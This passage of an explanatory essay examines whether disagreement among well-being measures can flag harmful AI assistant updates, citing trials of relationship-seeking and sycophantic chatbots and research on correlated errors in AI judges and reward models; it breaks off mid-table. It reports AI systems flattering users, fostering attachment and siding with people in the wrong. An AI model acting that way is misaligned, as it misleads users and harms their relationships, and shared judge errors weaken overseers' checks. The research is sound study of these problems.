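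This guarantee requires less than the original argument for the trigger because most of the hypotheses can be wrong. If one of the assistant's three measures always gets the direction right, a change that raises all three is an improvement, and the developer doesn't need to know which measure to trust. But at least one hypothesis must be true. Both papers state this assumption, and the example of time with friends violates it. In that example, every positive weighting of the three measures predicts a gain, and every prediction is wrong because the fourth component is missing.

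The learner in Li and colleagues' framework would not discover this mistake, since it receives the true answer only when it declines to give one. A developer who sends human reviewers only the cases where the measures disagree would miss it too. Later research weakens the assumption in some settings. *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (2016) cites algorithms that predict quantities without fully depending on the assumption, and related work that aims for low error instead of none.

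A system that acted only when many measures agreed perfectly would probably refer most changes to a human. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) describes a worst case for requiring unanimity, in which a learner searches for a single positive case among all combinations of n yes-or-no features. The learner can't be sure of its answers until it has seen 2ⁿ − 1 examples, which is more than a million for 20 features.

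### Accurate measures of different goods

In these learning models, the hypotheses are rival accounts of one truth, but well-being measures may accurately measure different goods, and philosophers disagree about which goods count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes three standard views. Hedonists hold that well-being is the balance of pleasure over pain. Desire theorists hold that it is the fulfillment of a person's desires, and many give priority to desires about life as a whole, or to those the person would have if fully informed. Objective-list theorists hold that some things, such as friendship or knowledge, are good for people whether or not they bring pleasure or satisfy a desire.

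The division comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* criticizes it and offers a broader classification, but Parfit's division is a useful guide to what a developer might measure. A hedonist would want frequent reports of feeling, a desire theorist would look at choices and life evaluations, and a list theorist would ask about friendships and achievements.

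Agreement among measures can't show which theory of well-being is right. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that gives people any experiences they like for the rest of their lives, without their knowing the experiences are simulated. Someone inside it could report excellent moods and high life satisfaction. Nozick thought plugging in would still be a mistake, because people want to do things and not just have the experience of doing them. A hedonist can reply that this intuition is unreliable.

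Measures can conflict even when they are accurate. In an example from Anderson and colleagues, pain and happiness ratings taken during childbirth may diverge, and better measurement won't make them agree. But some disagreements about childbirth do involve error. *In Pain Thou Shalt Bring Forth Children* reports that mothers' memories of labor pain, two days and two months later, were biased toward the average of the worst pain and the pain at the end. The length of the labor made little difference, so remembered pain is a poor measure of total pain. For example, two labors that both peak at 9 out of 10 and end at 5 might leave a similar memory of about 7, even if one lasted four hours and the other twelve.

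A gap between choice and momentary feeling can't distinguish a committed runner from an addict. In *Finding the Good in Grief*, Cholbi (2017) recalls running 30 or more miles a week and finding painless runs ungratifying. He took no pleasure in the pain, but it was part of an activity he valued. A fitness app might record low ratings during painful runs but a high return rate. The cocaine users in the button experiment also kept choosing something they didn't rate highly.

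A runner's training might raise their life evaluation, because they endorse the training on reflection. Desire theorists draw a similar distinction in response to one of Parfit's examples, an addictive drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong desire for it every morning. If all satisfied desires counted equally, taking the drug would improve a person's life. Giving priority to desires about life as a whole avoids this result for anyone who would prefer not to be an addict.

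A low score during grief may be compatible with something valuable. Cholbi's *Regret, Resilience, and the Nature of Grief* says that grief nearly always lowers subjective well-being at first, though the pain tends to fade within months. A bereaved user could therefore score poorly on the four-week questionnaire even if the assistant is helping. His *Finding the Good in Grief* argues that this pain is not merely a drawback. If it were, and two siblings had similar relationships with their late father, the one who felt less pain would be better off, which Cholbi finds far from obvious. In his view, grief can lead people to ask who they are without the person they have lost, and the pain is part of a process that can bring self-knowledge. A reply, *Grief's Badness and the Paradox of Grief* (2022), finds more merit in treating the pain as a drawback.

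This dispute affects how a developer should interpret agreement among the measures. A version of the assistant that distracted bereaved people might raise return visits, ratings and questionnaire scores together. If Cholbi is right, it could still deprive them of something valuable that none of the measures captures.

A demanding vocation can require years of discomfort for the sake of achievement, and a person's mood may stay low while their life evaluation rises. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of someone deciding whether a significant achievement is worth several years of considerable discomfort. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon denies that a gain over a whole life simply compensates for a sacrifice like this. The entry replies that people do weigh such goods against each other, for instance when a well-paid job would take them far from friends and family.

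The main theories give different reasons for judging each case, and sometimes different verdicts:

| | Hedonist theories | Desire theories | Objective-list theories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Childbirth | Good if joy, then and later, outweighs the pain | Good if she wants the child, even if she also wants the pain to stop | Can be good for the relationship it begins |
| Athletic training | Good if enjoyment and pride outweigh the discomfort | Good if the athlete wants the training, hardship included | Can be good as an achievement, even without much enjoyment |
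| Grief | Bad unless it leads to enough pleasure later | Can be good if the person would rather grieve than feel indifferent | Can be good as a source of self-knowledge |
| Demanding vocation | Bad if the discomfort outweighs later satisfaction | Good if it fits what the person, when well informed, wants from life | Good as an achievement, though lost friendships count against it |

Versions of the same theory can also differ. The philosopher Fred Feldman's attitudinal hedonism treats pleasure as an attitude, such as being glad about something, instead of a bodily sensation. *Chapter Five*, a set of study questions from Broadview Press, covers Feldman's idea of "happy pains" and whether a woman can be happy while giving birth. An attitudinal hedonist could count a mother's gladness about the birth as pleasure even while she is in pain.

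Whether a gap between well-being measures counts as proxy failure or value conflict depends partly on the theory of well-being. Suppose a runner keeps returning to training that is unpleasant overall. To a strict hedonist, who counts only pleasure, the return rate is a misleading proxy. Someone who also values achievement may see two accurate measures in conflict. More data about the runner won't resolve the disagreement between them.

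A developer can still learn something about why the measures disagree by asking what would make them agree. If people gave high ratings because the assistant flattered them, they may rate the same advice lower a month later, once they have seen how it turned out. That would suggest that the original ratings were a poor measure of well-being. If the measures still disagree after the developer has corrected every known error, they are more likely to be tracking different goods.

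Suppose a new version encourages more people to train hard or persist with difficult work. Their daily moods fall while their life evaluations rise, so the trigger fires. If both measures are accurate and no proxy has failed, this is a false alarm. But as with option B, whether the change is an improvement depends on the weights. People may reasonably weigh comfort and achievement differently, which is a good reason to ask a human, preferably the person affected.

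## False alarms and missed failures in trials with people

Several recent trials recorded use, pleasure and well-being for the same people over days or weeks. None ran a disagreement trigger, but we can work out from their results when one would have fired and whether it would have been right.

### Four weeks of relationship-seeking AI

Kirk and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence. Their relationship-seeking AI makes jokes, expresses simulated emotion, mentions experiences it never had and shows an interest in the person. Instructing a model to do this is unreliable because users can ask it to change its style, so the researchers trained a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers that they add to the model's internal activity while it processes text. Adding the vector makes the answers warmer, and subtracting it makes them colder and more formal. The researchers created five versions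 of the model by multiplying the vector by −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. In a preliminary study, 297 people rated the versions, and perceived warmth rose steadily with the multiplier while the answers stayed coherent.

The two main trials involved 3,534 adults in the UK. In the larger one, 2,028 people signed up to talk with the AI for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people had a single session and answered follow-up questions about a month later. Random assignment determined which version of the AI each person used, whether they discussed personal problems or UK policy, and whether the AI had access to their earlier conversations.

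The table compares the two relationship-seeking versions with the two relationship-avoiding ones. Points are on 100-point scales.

| Effect of relationship-seeking | One session | Four weeks of sessions |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging people found the AI | +11 points | +4 points by the twentieth session |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | no reading yet | +6 points, averaged over the month |
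| Wish for AI companionship in future | +0.6 points a month later | +5.8 points |
| Emotional health | no detectable effect a month later | −0.02 standard deviations |

Engagement ratings fell by 0.17 points per session for the relationship-seeking versions and rose by 0.19 for the relationship-avoiding ones, so the relationship-seeking versions' advantage shrank. People found the two kinds equally helpful throughout. Sadness at the end of the week, which the researchers call separation distress, rose by 1.9 points a week across all versions, and slightly faster for the relationship-seeking ones.

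These are self-reports, but the researchers also recorded a choice. At the end of the trial, people could leave at once or spend unpaid time saying goodbye to the AI. About 44% said goodbye, compared with 28% in a single-session trial, and they had reported much more separation distress than those who left without saying goodbye (66 points against 36). The comparison between trials isn't randomized, and relationship-seeking versions of the AI as a whole did not get significantly more goodbyes than relationship-avoiding ones. Still, the goodbyes suggest that the question about sadness measured something real.

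Kirk and colleagues combined standard questionnaires into two scores: emotional health, which mainly covers well-being, depression and anxiety, and social health, which covers loneliness and social connection. The 95% confidence interval for the average effect of relationship-seeking was −0.10 to +0.06 standard deviations on emotional health and −0.04 to +0.13 on social health. The researchers found no discernible benefit. If the developer's goal is health, this is a proxy failure, because engagement and demand for companionship rose without a discernible improvement in health.

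A developer who tested these versions for one session would have seen an 11-point advantage and no sign of a problem. Asking about health a month later would not have helped, because people in the single-session trial had stopped using the AI. Anderson and colleagues argue more generally that one-session tests provide little evidence about harms that build up through many small nudges.

Kirk and colleagues scored 100 commercial models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. The median 2025 model corresponded to a multiplier of 0.28. In the trial, appeal and attachment both peaked at moderate levels of relationship-seeking, so a developer who chose the most appealing version would also have chosen one of the versions people became most attached to.

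### A trigger based on individual trends

Kirk and colleagues also estimated a trend for each person's liking and wanting. Liking combined people's ratings, after every session, of how engaging and how likeable the AI was. Wanting came from the weekly question about sadness. The right-hand column below, calculated here from the published shares, shows the share of people who would fall into each group if the two trends were unrelated.

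| Trend over the month | Share of people | Share if trends were unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Liked and wanted the AI more | 45.2% | 40% |
| Liked and wanted it less | 18.1% | 13% |
| Liked it more, wanted it less | 13.8% | 19% |
| Liked it less, wanted it more | 23.0% | 28% |

A trigger that fires whenever liking and wanting trend in opposite directions would fire for 36.8% of people. More than a third of them came to like the AI more and want it less. Kirk and colleagues regard this as healthy satiation, and it resembles what happens when an assistant has solved someone's problem. A developer can avoid these alarms by having the trigger fire only when wanting rises and liking falls, which would happen for 23.0% of people.

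Most of the remaining alarms probably don't indicate a problem with the AI either. Rising wanting and falling liking were each common, so 28% of people would have shown both if the two trends were independent. The actual figure is lower because liking and wanting tended to move together.

The individual trends are also noisy. The statistical method pulls uncertain trends toward the trial's average, which is reasonable for estimation but a problem for an alarm. Since separation distress rose on average, someone whose four answers showed no clear pattern would usually be classified as wanting the AI more. The classification also ignores the size of the change, so a one-point rise in sadness counts the same as a thirty-point rise.

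Trends can also come from repeated use, whatever the version. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people sought relationship advice from an AI on five consecutive days. Some used a model that remembered earlier sessions or had a summary of their answers to a long survey, and others used one with no personal information. Changes in how close people felt to the AI, and how useful and competent they found it, came more from repeated exposure than from personalization. A developer who had just added a memory feature and tracked only the people using it could easily have credited the feature with these changes.

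### How much one alarm reveals

Kirk and colleagues report that the odds of wanting the AI more while liking it less were 1.28 times as high with the relationship-seeking versions. They estimate one additional case for every 23 users, a figure called the number needed to harm.

Together these figures determine how common the pattern was in each group. The following is a derivation, not a result from the paper. If p is the share of people with the pattern in the relationship-seeking group and q is the share in the relationship-avoiding group, then:

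p − q = 1/23 ≈ 0.043

[p / (1 − p)] ÷ [q / (1 − q)] = 1.28

The solution is p ≈ 0.251 and q ≈ 0.207, or about 25% and 21%. (The equations have a second solution, with both shares above 70%, but it doesn't fit the overall figure of 23.0%.)

Suppose a developer initially thinks a person is equally likely to have used a relationship-seeking version or the other kind, and then sees an alarm for that person. Out of 1,000 people using each kind, the alarm would fire for 251 who used a relationship-seeking version and 207 who used the other. The probability that this person used a relationship-seeking version is therefore 251 out of 458, or about 55%. If the alarm had not fired, it would be about 49%. The developer learns little from the alarm, and where harmful versions are rare, most alarms would be false.

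By the same figures, the relationship-seeking versions caused about 44 of the 251 alarms, or roughly one in six. The other 207 or so would be expected with a relationship-avoiding version too.

The alarm is slightly more informative when the groups compared differ more. People who discussed personal problems with a relationship-seeking version had 1.70 times the odds of showing the pattern as people who discussed policy with a relationship-avoiding version, and the number needed to harm was 11. By the same derivation, the rates were about 27% and 18%, so one alarm raises the probability that a person was in the first group from 50% to about 60%.

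Keeping the size of the gap, not just its sign, also helps. In another version of their analysis, Kirk and colleagues subtracted each person's liking trend from their wanting trend, and the companionship conditions raised the average difference by 0.44 to 0.65 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random person from the companionship group would have a larger gap than a random person from the comparison group 62% to 68% of the time. That is still weak evidence about one person. In that version, the share who wanted the AI more and liked it less was 23.4% and the number needed to harm was 20, so the exact figures depend somewhat on the analysis.

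### Individual alarms and group averages

The same trial gives much clearer results for groups. About 800 people used the relationship-seeking versions and about 800 used the relationship-avoiding ones. With that many people, the difference in how often the alarm pattern occurred was only just distinguishable from chance (p = 0.025, one-sided). The differences in average engagement (7.4 points, confidence interval 5.4 to 9.5) and in separation distress were far clearer.

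A developer would still have to compare the right measures. Liking and wanting conflict only in their trends, and the faster rise in separation distress was barely statistically significant. The gap is clearer between measures of attachment, which rose, and scores on health questionnaires, which did not change. A trigger that responds when one measure stalls could detect this gap, but only after the questionnaires are returned at the end of the month.

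Disagreement between reliance and helpfulness could have been a useful warning in one comparison of topics. People who discussed personal problems relied on the AI 8.6 points more than people who discussed policy, but found it 4.3 points less helpful. The gap in reliance grew from 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth. At the end of the month, those who had discussed personal problems had slightly worse emotional health, by 0.09 standard deviations. A trigger that compared reliance with helpfulness would have fired weeks before the health result arrived.

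These conversations may not have done any damage, though. People who discussed personal problems for a month had similar emotional health to people in the single-session trial, while those who discussed policy had better. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the personal conversations were more a missed opportunity than a direct harm, but even that is tentative because people weren't randomly assigned between the two trials.

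The health results also don't show whether the individual alarms were correct. They are averages for randomly assigned groups, and an average near zero could combine gains for some people with losses for others. The 23.0% who came to want the AI more and like it less may have been worse off than the rest, or no different. Calling their alarms false assumes that the pattern matters only as a sign of which version they used. Four weeks may also be too short for dependence to affect anyone's health.

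### Sycophantic AI and measures that agree

In the trial of relationship-seeking AI, a developer with enough measures could have noticed some disagreement among them. But research on sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to agree with or flatter users too much, shows how a trigger can miss a failure because the same version scores best on all its measures.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first tested how common sycophancy is. They gave 11 leading models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged all these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

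They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the US. In two of them, with 804 and 801 people, participants imagined themselves in a dispute that the forum had judged against them and read a reply that endorsed or criticized their actions. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic AI over eight rounds of live chat. The table shows the effect of sycophancy in points on a seven-point scale.

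| | Imagined dispute (804 people) | Live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the AI's ability | +0.47 | +0.43 |
| Trust in its integrity | +0.61 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 | +0.61 |
| Belief in being right | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −0.49 |

A developer would most likely track the first four measures. In the live chat, their effects lie between +0.43 and +0.61, a gap of 0.18 points, so a disagreement trigger would not fire and the sycophantic version would look better on all four. Adding willingness to repair the relationship widens the gap to 1.10 points. In the imagined dispute, adding it widens the gap from 0.36 to 2.17 points. The measures disagreed after only one conversation, but the researchers had to ask about the other person in the dispute to detect this.

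In the imagined disputes, other people had already judged the person to be in the wrong, so the person's belief in being right is more plausibly a sign of harm than a benefit. A developer might still treat that confidence as a benefit, which would add one more measure in favor of sycophancy.

Measuring trust would not have protected users either. Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a reply came from an AI and others that it came from a person. The AI label lowered ratings of trust and quality, but the sycophantic reply influenced participants' judgment equally under both labels. Many participants also described the sycophantic AI as objective or honest.

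Willingness to apologize is only an intention, but the letters that participants wrote to the other person differed in the same direction, with 75% admitting fault or apologizing after non-sycophantic replies and 50% after sycophantic ones. These experiments had no neutral AI, so part of the difference may come from criticism making people more apologetic. Some people in the live chats may have had nothing to apologize for. The harm also fell partly on the other person in the dispute, so a measure of the user's own well-being might not have detected it.

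Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, address two of these gaps by adding a neutral AI and following people for three weeks. They assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI. Those with an AI discussed a personal problem with it 12 times. After each session, people with the sycophantic AI felt better than those with the neutral one, rated their AI as more understanding and helpful, and were more inclined to act on its advice. By the end, they were almost as willing to seek advice from it as from friends and family.

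They were also less satisfied with their real social interactions, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. The difference was small, at 0.2 standard deviations, and the measure was preregistered as exploratory. The researchers also deliberately chose topics where people were considering something unwise, which makes sycophancy more likely to do harm than in everyday use.

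For a trigger, the more important result is that the findings varied with the choice of measure. Time spent with other people, feeling understood by them, and emotional well-being did not differ significantly between the sycophantic and neutral groups. A developer who had held out any one of these measures would have seen no decline. A trigger that responds to stalled measures might still have fired, since session ratings were higher for the sycophantic AI and the held-out measure didn't improve.

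Some warning was available much earlier. In a separate experiment with 592 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic AI made participants expect that being understood by a friend, partner or relative would take more effort. They also felt more strongly that they had already talked the problem through enough. Both effects were small, at 0.18 and 0.26 standard deviations. A developer could ask questions like these in a short survey after the first conversation, without waiting three weeks.

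Choice data would have supported the opposite conclusion. When 500 people tried all three styles without labels, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic AI. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

### Heavy use, passing dips and real gains

Heavy chatbot use is an obvious warning sign to combine with a measure of well-being, but it is hard to interpret. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. People who spent more time using it were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it at the end of the trial, and socialized less with other people, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. A trigger that compared each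 person's use with their loneliness would have flagged many of them.

The researchers assigned people to type or speak but did not assign how long they used it, so something else, such as a breakup, could have caused both the loneliness and the extra use. People with an expressive voice version used it for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text. For a given amount of use, they were also slightly less lonely and less dependent than the text group, although this advantage faded at high levels of use. So more use went with worse outcomes when comparing individuals, but the pattern was less simple when comparing versions, which is the comparison a developer needs to choose between them.

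Fang and colleagues also found that, across all groups, loneliness fell slightly over the month but contact with other people fell too, so two measures of social well-being disagreed. Every participant used a chatbot, so the researchers could not rule out holidays or the season as the cause. A trigger that compared people only with their own starting point might have raised a false alarm.

*Living with AI Companions* (2026), a survey of people who use the companion app Character.AI, raises a similar problem of cause and effect. It measured intensity of use and well-being at two points in time, and reports that sustained companionship predicts lower well-being through less contact with other people. Measuring twice helps establish which came first, but without random assignment it can't show that the companion caused the decline. The well-being score also averages six answers, including ones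 about loneliness, life satisfaction and belonging, so a trigger that used only this score could not detect disagreement among them.

A disagreement can also be real but temporary. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, people who talked with the AI about a personal problem reported lower well-being right afterward than people who talked about hobbies, but the difference was gone two to three weeks later. A trigger that compared willingness to follow advice with mood on the same day could have fired because talking about a problem is briefly unpleasant. Mood after a session was also a poor guide to later well-being in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, but in the opposite direction, as relationship-seeking AI improved mood immediately after conversations without improving health over the month.

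Measures can also rise together for good reasons. When Luettgau and colleagues gave some versions of the AI access to information about the user, people followed those versions' advice more often (77.7% compared with 73.6%) and reported higher well-being at follow-up. A trigger based on disagreement between these measures would correctly not have fired.

A system built to improve well-being can produce larger gains. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a randomized trial of a well-being AI for students at several institutions. Loneliness fell in both groups over the semester, but it fell faster among students with the AI. Their resilience also rose, while the control group's stayed the same. The AI mainly affected positive feelings, partly by preventing some of them from declining. A trigger based on the assumption that positive and negative feelings would improve equally could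 have fired here, and one that didn't use a control group could have missed the prevented decline.

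## Errors that all the measures share

In the live chats run by Cheng and colleagues, sycophancy raised ratings, trust and the intention to return by similar amounts, so a trigger that compared only those measures would not have fired. How much such a trigger can miss depends on how much of the measures' error is shared rather than specific to each one. Afrin and Shihab analyze this split for panels of AI judges, and the same mathematics applies to well-being measures.

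### Shared and separate error

A measure's error is the difference between its result and the true change in well-being, on the common scale. Suppose a new version of the assistant raises well-being by 0.2, but the three measures show gains of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.8. Their errors are +0.6, +0.3 and +0.6. The average error is +0.5, so a developer who averages the measures overestimates the benefit by 0.5. The errors differ from that average by +0.1, −0.2 and +0.1, and D depends only on these differences. D is 0.02 here, and it would still be 0.02 if the average error were +5 and these differences stayed the same.

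Flattery, or any other influence that affects every measure equally, changes the measures' average error but not the differences between them. Those differences mostly reflect influences on single measures, such as a bug that miscounts return visits.

Afrin and Shihab give a formula for the typical size of each part over many options. Suppose there are J measures, each with an error that averages zero and has variance s², and that r is the average correlation between the errors of two measures. If the measures have no separate offsets for particular topics, then:

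variance of the average's error = s² × (1/J + r(J − 1)/J)

expected D = s² × (1 − r)(J − 1)/J

The variance of the average comes from adding up J variances of s² and J(J − 1) covariances of rs², then dividing by J². D is the average squared error minus the square of the average error, so its expected value is s² minus the variance of the average's error. The two quantities therefore always add up to s². With three measures and s² = 1, they are:

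| Average correlation of errors (r) | Variance of the average's error | Expected D |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.8 | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 |

As the errors become more correlated, the average gets less reliable, but the measures also disagree less, so D is less likely to raise an alarm. The developer can't tell from D which row applies, because the error variance s² is also unknown. An expected D of 0.13 fits errors with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, but it also fits uncorrelated errors with a variance of 0.2. The average's error has a variance of 0.87 in the first case and 0.07 in the second.

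The table compares sets of measures with the same total error. In practice, a new shared error will often add to the existing errors. D then stays the same, so even a developer who has kept a careful record of past disagreement will have no reason to suspect a problem.

Adding measures of the same kind helps little. If each measure's error has a variance of 1 and any two errors have a correlation of 0.8, going from 3 measures to 30 reduces the variance of the average's error from 0.87 to 0.81, and no number of measures can bring it below 0.8.

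The formulas are approximate for real judges, whose errors do not all have the same variance. For one pair of reward models, Afrin and Shihab estimated s² at about 0.84 and r at about 0.65. With those values, the formulas predict a D of 0.147, but the measured value was 0.176.

### Why scores alone cannot reveal a shared error

Afrin and Shihab prove that no calculation based only on the measures can identify a shared error, so replacing D with a more sophisticated statistic would not solve the problem.

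Suppose all three measures put version P at +0.6, version Q at 0 and version R at −0.6. P may be the best and R the worst, or the three versions may be equally good and people may just describe their lives more cheerfully after using P. Both explanations produce the same scores, so any calculation from the scores gives the same answer under both. The general proof uses the same idea: adding any pattern of values across the options to the true goal, and subtracting it from every measure's error, changes the truth but leaves the scores the same. Collecting data from more users would reduce the random noise but would not help to choose between the explanations.

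Some shared errors don't affect how the options rank. If a sunny month raises all the measures equally for P, Q and R, the developer can still rank the versions correctly. The dangerous errors vary from one option to another, so they can change which option looks best.

To account for shared errors, the developer has to add an assumption or an outside check. The argument for the trigger already depends on the assumption that errors are separate. A weaker assumption is that shared influences have a particular statistical structure, which a method called CARE uses to estimate them. Afrin and Shihab tried CARE on a panel of five judges choosing among 32 candidate answers to each math problem. The answers it selected were correct 9.2% of the time, compared with 10.0% for a plain average of the judges, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

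An outside check is other evidence about the true goal, such as in-depth interviews with a sample of users. It has errors too, and these can be mistaken for an error that the measures share. If an interviewer underrates a version, for example, all three measures look too high by comparison. Afrin and Shihab show that a single noisy check adds the full variance of its noise to the apparent variance of the average's error, while D stays the same.

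A second check can remove this distortion. For each option, the developer subtracts each check from the measures' average and multiplies the two differences together, then averages the products over many options. If the noise in the two checks is independent, it cancels out, leaving the variance of the average's real error. Afrin and Shihab confirmed this in a simulation where the true variance was 0.625. When the noise in each check had a variance of 0.5, one check gave an estimate of 1.121, and two checks gave 0.623.

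It is hard to find two checks whose errors are independent of each other and of the measures. Interviews with users and a second questionnaire would not qualify, because both rely on the same person's account. Afrin and Shihab recommend checks that work by different mechanisms. Using two AI models from different families is not enough. They compared two reward models that were not on their panel, whose rankings of answers had a correlation of 0.42 on math problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Advice about a quarrel with a sister is much more like an open-ended prompt than a math problem.

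Even good checks may provide too little data for a guarantee. Afrin and Shihab used the two-check method to construct a certificate, an upper limit on how much a panel's score can overstate the quality of the answer it selects. They tested it on 80 math problems, comparing two answers for each. One check compared each answer with the known solution, which makes it a perfect check, and the other was a reward model.

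The estimated variance of the error was small, with a median of 0.017. But a guarantee has to allow for an unlucky sample, and this one relied on almost no assumptions about the errors except that they fell within a fixed range. With only 80 problems, the allowance was about 0.61, or 36 times the median estimate. So in all 855 combinations of panel, selection rule and number of candidates, the certificate's limit was the largest value the scoring scale permitted, which made it correct but useless.

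The allowance shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so reducing it to the size of the estimate would take about 100,000 problems. No developer will arrange that many in-depth interviews. Roughly estimating the shared error without a guarantee would probably need far fewer.

### Two frozen sensors near Perpignan

On November 27, 2008, an Airbus A320 crashed into the Mediterranean near Perpignan, France, killing all seven people on board. The plane had three sensors measuring its angle of attack, roughly the angle at which it meets the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the plane stalls.

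Albright (2016) reproduces the findings of the BEA, the French agency that investigated the accident. Three days before the flight, workers had rinsed the plane without protecting the sensors, and water got into two of them. During the cruise, the water froze and both sensors stuck at almost the same time, at 4.2 and 3.8 degrees. Because the readings were so similar, the monitoring system gave no warning. The Flight Safety Foundation reports the BEA's conclusion that the crew did not know ice had blocked the sensors.

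The crew later slowed the plane to test its automatic protection against stalling. They were supposed to do this at 14,000 feet but improvised it at about 4,000. They waited for the protection to engage, but the stuck sensors' shared error had disabled it, and the plane slowed until it stalled. The third sensor was working, and a stall warning sounded at about the right angle, but the crew lost control during the recovery. The accident also had other causes, including the low altitude and the crew's lack of training for such a test.

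*A321, en-route, near Pamplona Spain, 2014* describes an incident in which a flight computer discarded data from the only sensor that had not frozen, because it differed from the data from the other two. A developer who drops whichever well-being measure disagrees with the majority likewise risks dropping a correct one.

At Perpignan, an outside check detected the problem. One computer estimated the plane's weight from its angle of attack, while another calculated it from the takeoff weight and the fuel used. The stuck sensors made the two figures differ, and a cockpit display showed a message to check the weight, but the crew didn't notice it. The comparison worked because water in a sensor doesn't affect a calculation based on fuel. The developer of an assistant needs a check like this and someone who will notice when it detects a problem.

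### How many independent votes a panel contains

Researchers have measured shared error most thoroughly in AI judges, because they can give the judges questions with known answers. They often express the result as an effective number of votes, which is the number of independent judges whose average would be equally reliable:

effective number = J / (1 + (J − 1)r)

Three measures with a correlation of 0.8 between their errors are therefore worth 3/2.6, or about 1.15 independent measures.

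Afrin and Shihab found that four reward models from three model families supplied about 1.5 effective votes. However, they measured the models' errors against another reward model. Independent noise in that reference model would look like error shared by the four and make the estimate too low. Any biases it shared with the four would cancel in the comparison and make the estimate too high.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families against a better standard, the majority view of 100 people on each question. The models judged whether one statement followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to only 2.18 independent ones. The panel's majority vote was correct 72.0% of the time, almost the same as the best single model at 71.8%. Judges with the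 same individual error rates but independent errors would have reached about 94%.

Unanimous cases matter most for a disagreement trigger because it would not fire on them. The nine judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 questions and wrong on 9.1% of those. Judges whose errors were independent would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Agreement was still somewhat informative, since the panel was right 90.9% of the time when it was unanimous and 63.1% of the time when it was not. A developer could reasonably use disagreement to decide which cases to examine first, but not to conclude that the rest are safe.

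Kohli also tried several ways to make the judges more independent. Rewording the question and changing the order of the options made almost no difference. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more correlated and reduced the effective number to 1.94. Choosing models from different companies barely helped. The average correlation was about 0.44 for two models from the same family and 0.39 for two from different families, and the three most correlated pairs were all between models from different families.

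Part of the reason may be that capable models increasingly make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both answered incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Replacing the judges with newer, more accurate models may therefore reduce their total error but make the remaining errors harder to detect through disagreement.

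Shared errors also limit the use of AI as an outside check. Kim and colleagues found that when one model graded others, it overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. The effect was stronger for models from the same company. A developer who uses a model to estimate from conversations how users are doing should therefore avoid one closely related to the assistant.

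*Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) had already raised doubts about disagreement as a guide to error. Gleave and Irving trained groups of reward models to predict which of two summaries people would prefer. They used the models' disagreement, measured as the variance of their predictions, to estimate where the group was likely to be wrong. The rank correlation between this variance and the actual error was 0.25 for a group of 3 models and never exceeded 0.36, even with 42 models. When they used disagreement to choose which comparisons people should label, the resulting models were no better than those trained on randomly chosen comparisons.

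Gleave and Irving suspected that their models were too alike because they had made them all by adjusting a single language model. The newer results suggest that starting from different models helps less than one might hope.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that training on the average of many reward models approaches the result of training on the true reward if the models' errors are unbiased, but not if the models share errors.

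### One respondent behind several measures

People are more independent of each other than AI judges are. Kohli estimated that ten people answering the same questions supply between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes, depending on the set of questions. But a developer who collects a session rating, a daily mood report and a four-week questionnaire usually gets all three from the same person, which is more like asking one judge three times than asking three people.

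A person's mood and the way they use rating scales can each affect several of their answers at once. Someone who has just had good news may give higher scores to the assistant, their day and their life as a whole. Some people rarely give scores below 8 out of 10, while others rarely go above 6.

Random assignment balances cheerful people and generous raters across versions, but it can't remove errors that the assistant itself causes. A version that leaves people briefly elated just before each survey, or teaches them to describe their lives more positively, raises all their answers. These shared errors matter most for a trigger because they vary with the version the developer is testing.

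Choice data avoid rating scales but can still share the error, because flattery may also bring people back more often.

The formulas show how much a developer could gain from a different source. Suppose mood contributes 0.5 to the variance of each self-report's error, rating habits 0.3, and causes specific to that report 0.2. These invented numbers give a total error variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8 between errors, as in the earlier table. The developer could add a fourth self-report or replace one of the three with a report from the user's partner. Suppose the partner's report is as accurate as a self-report, but its errors are independent of the self-reports' errors.

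| Measures | Variance of the average's error | Expected D |
|---|---|---|
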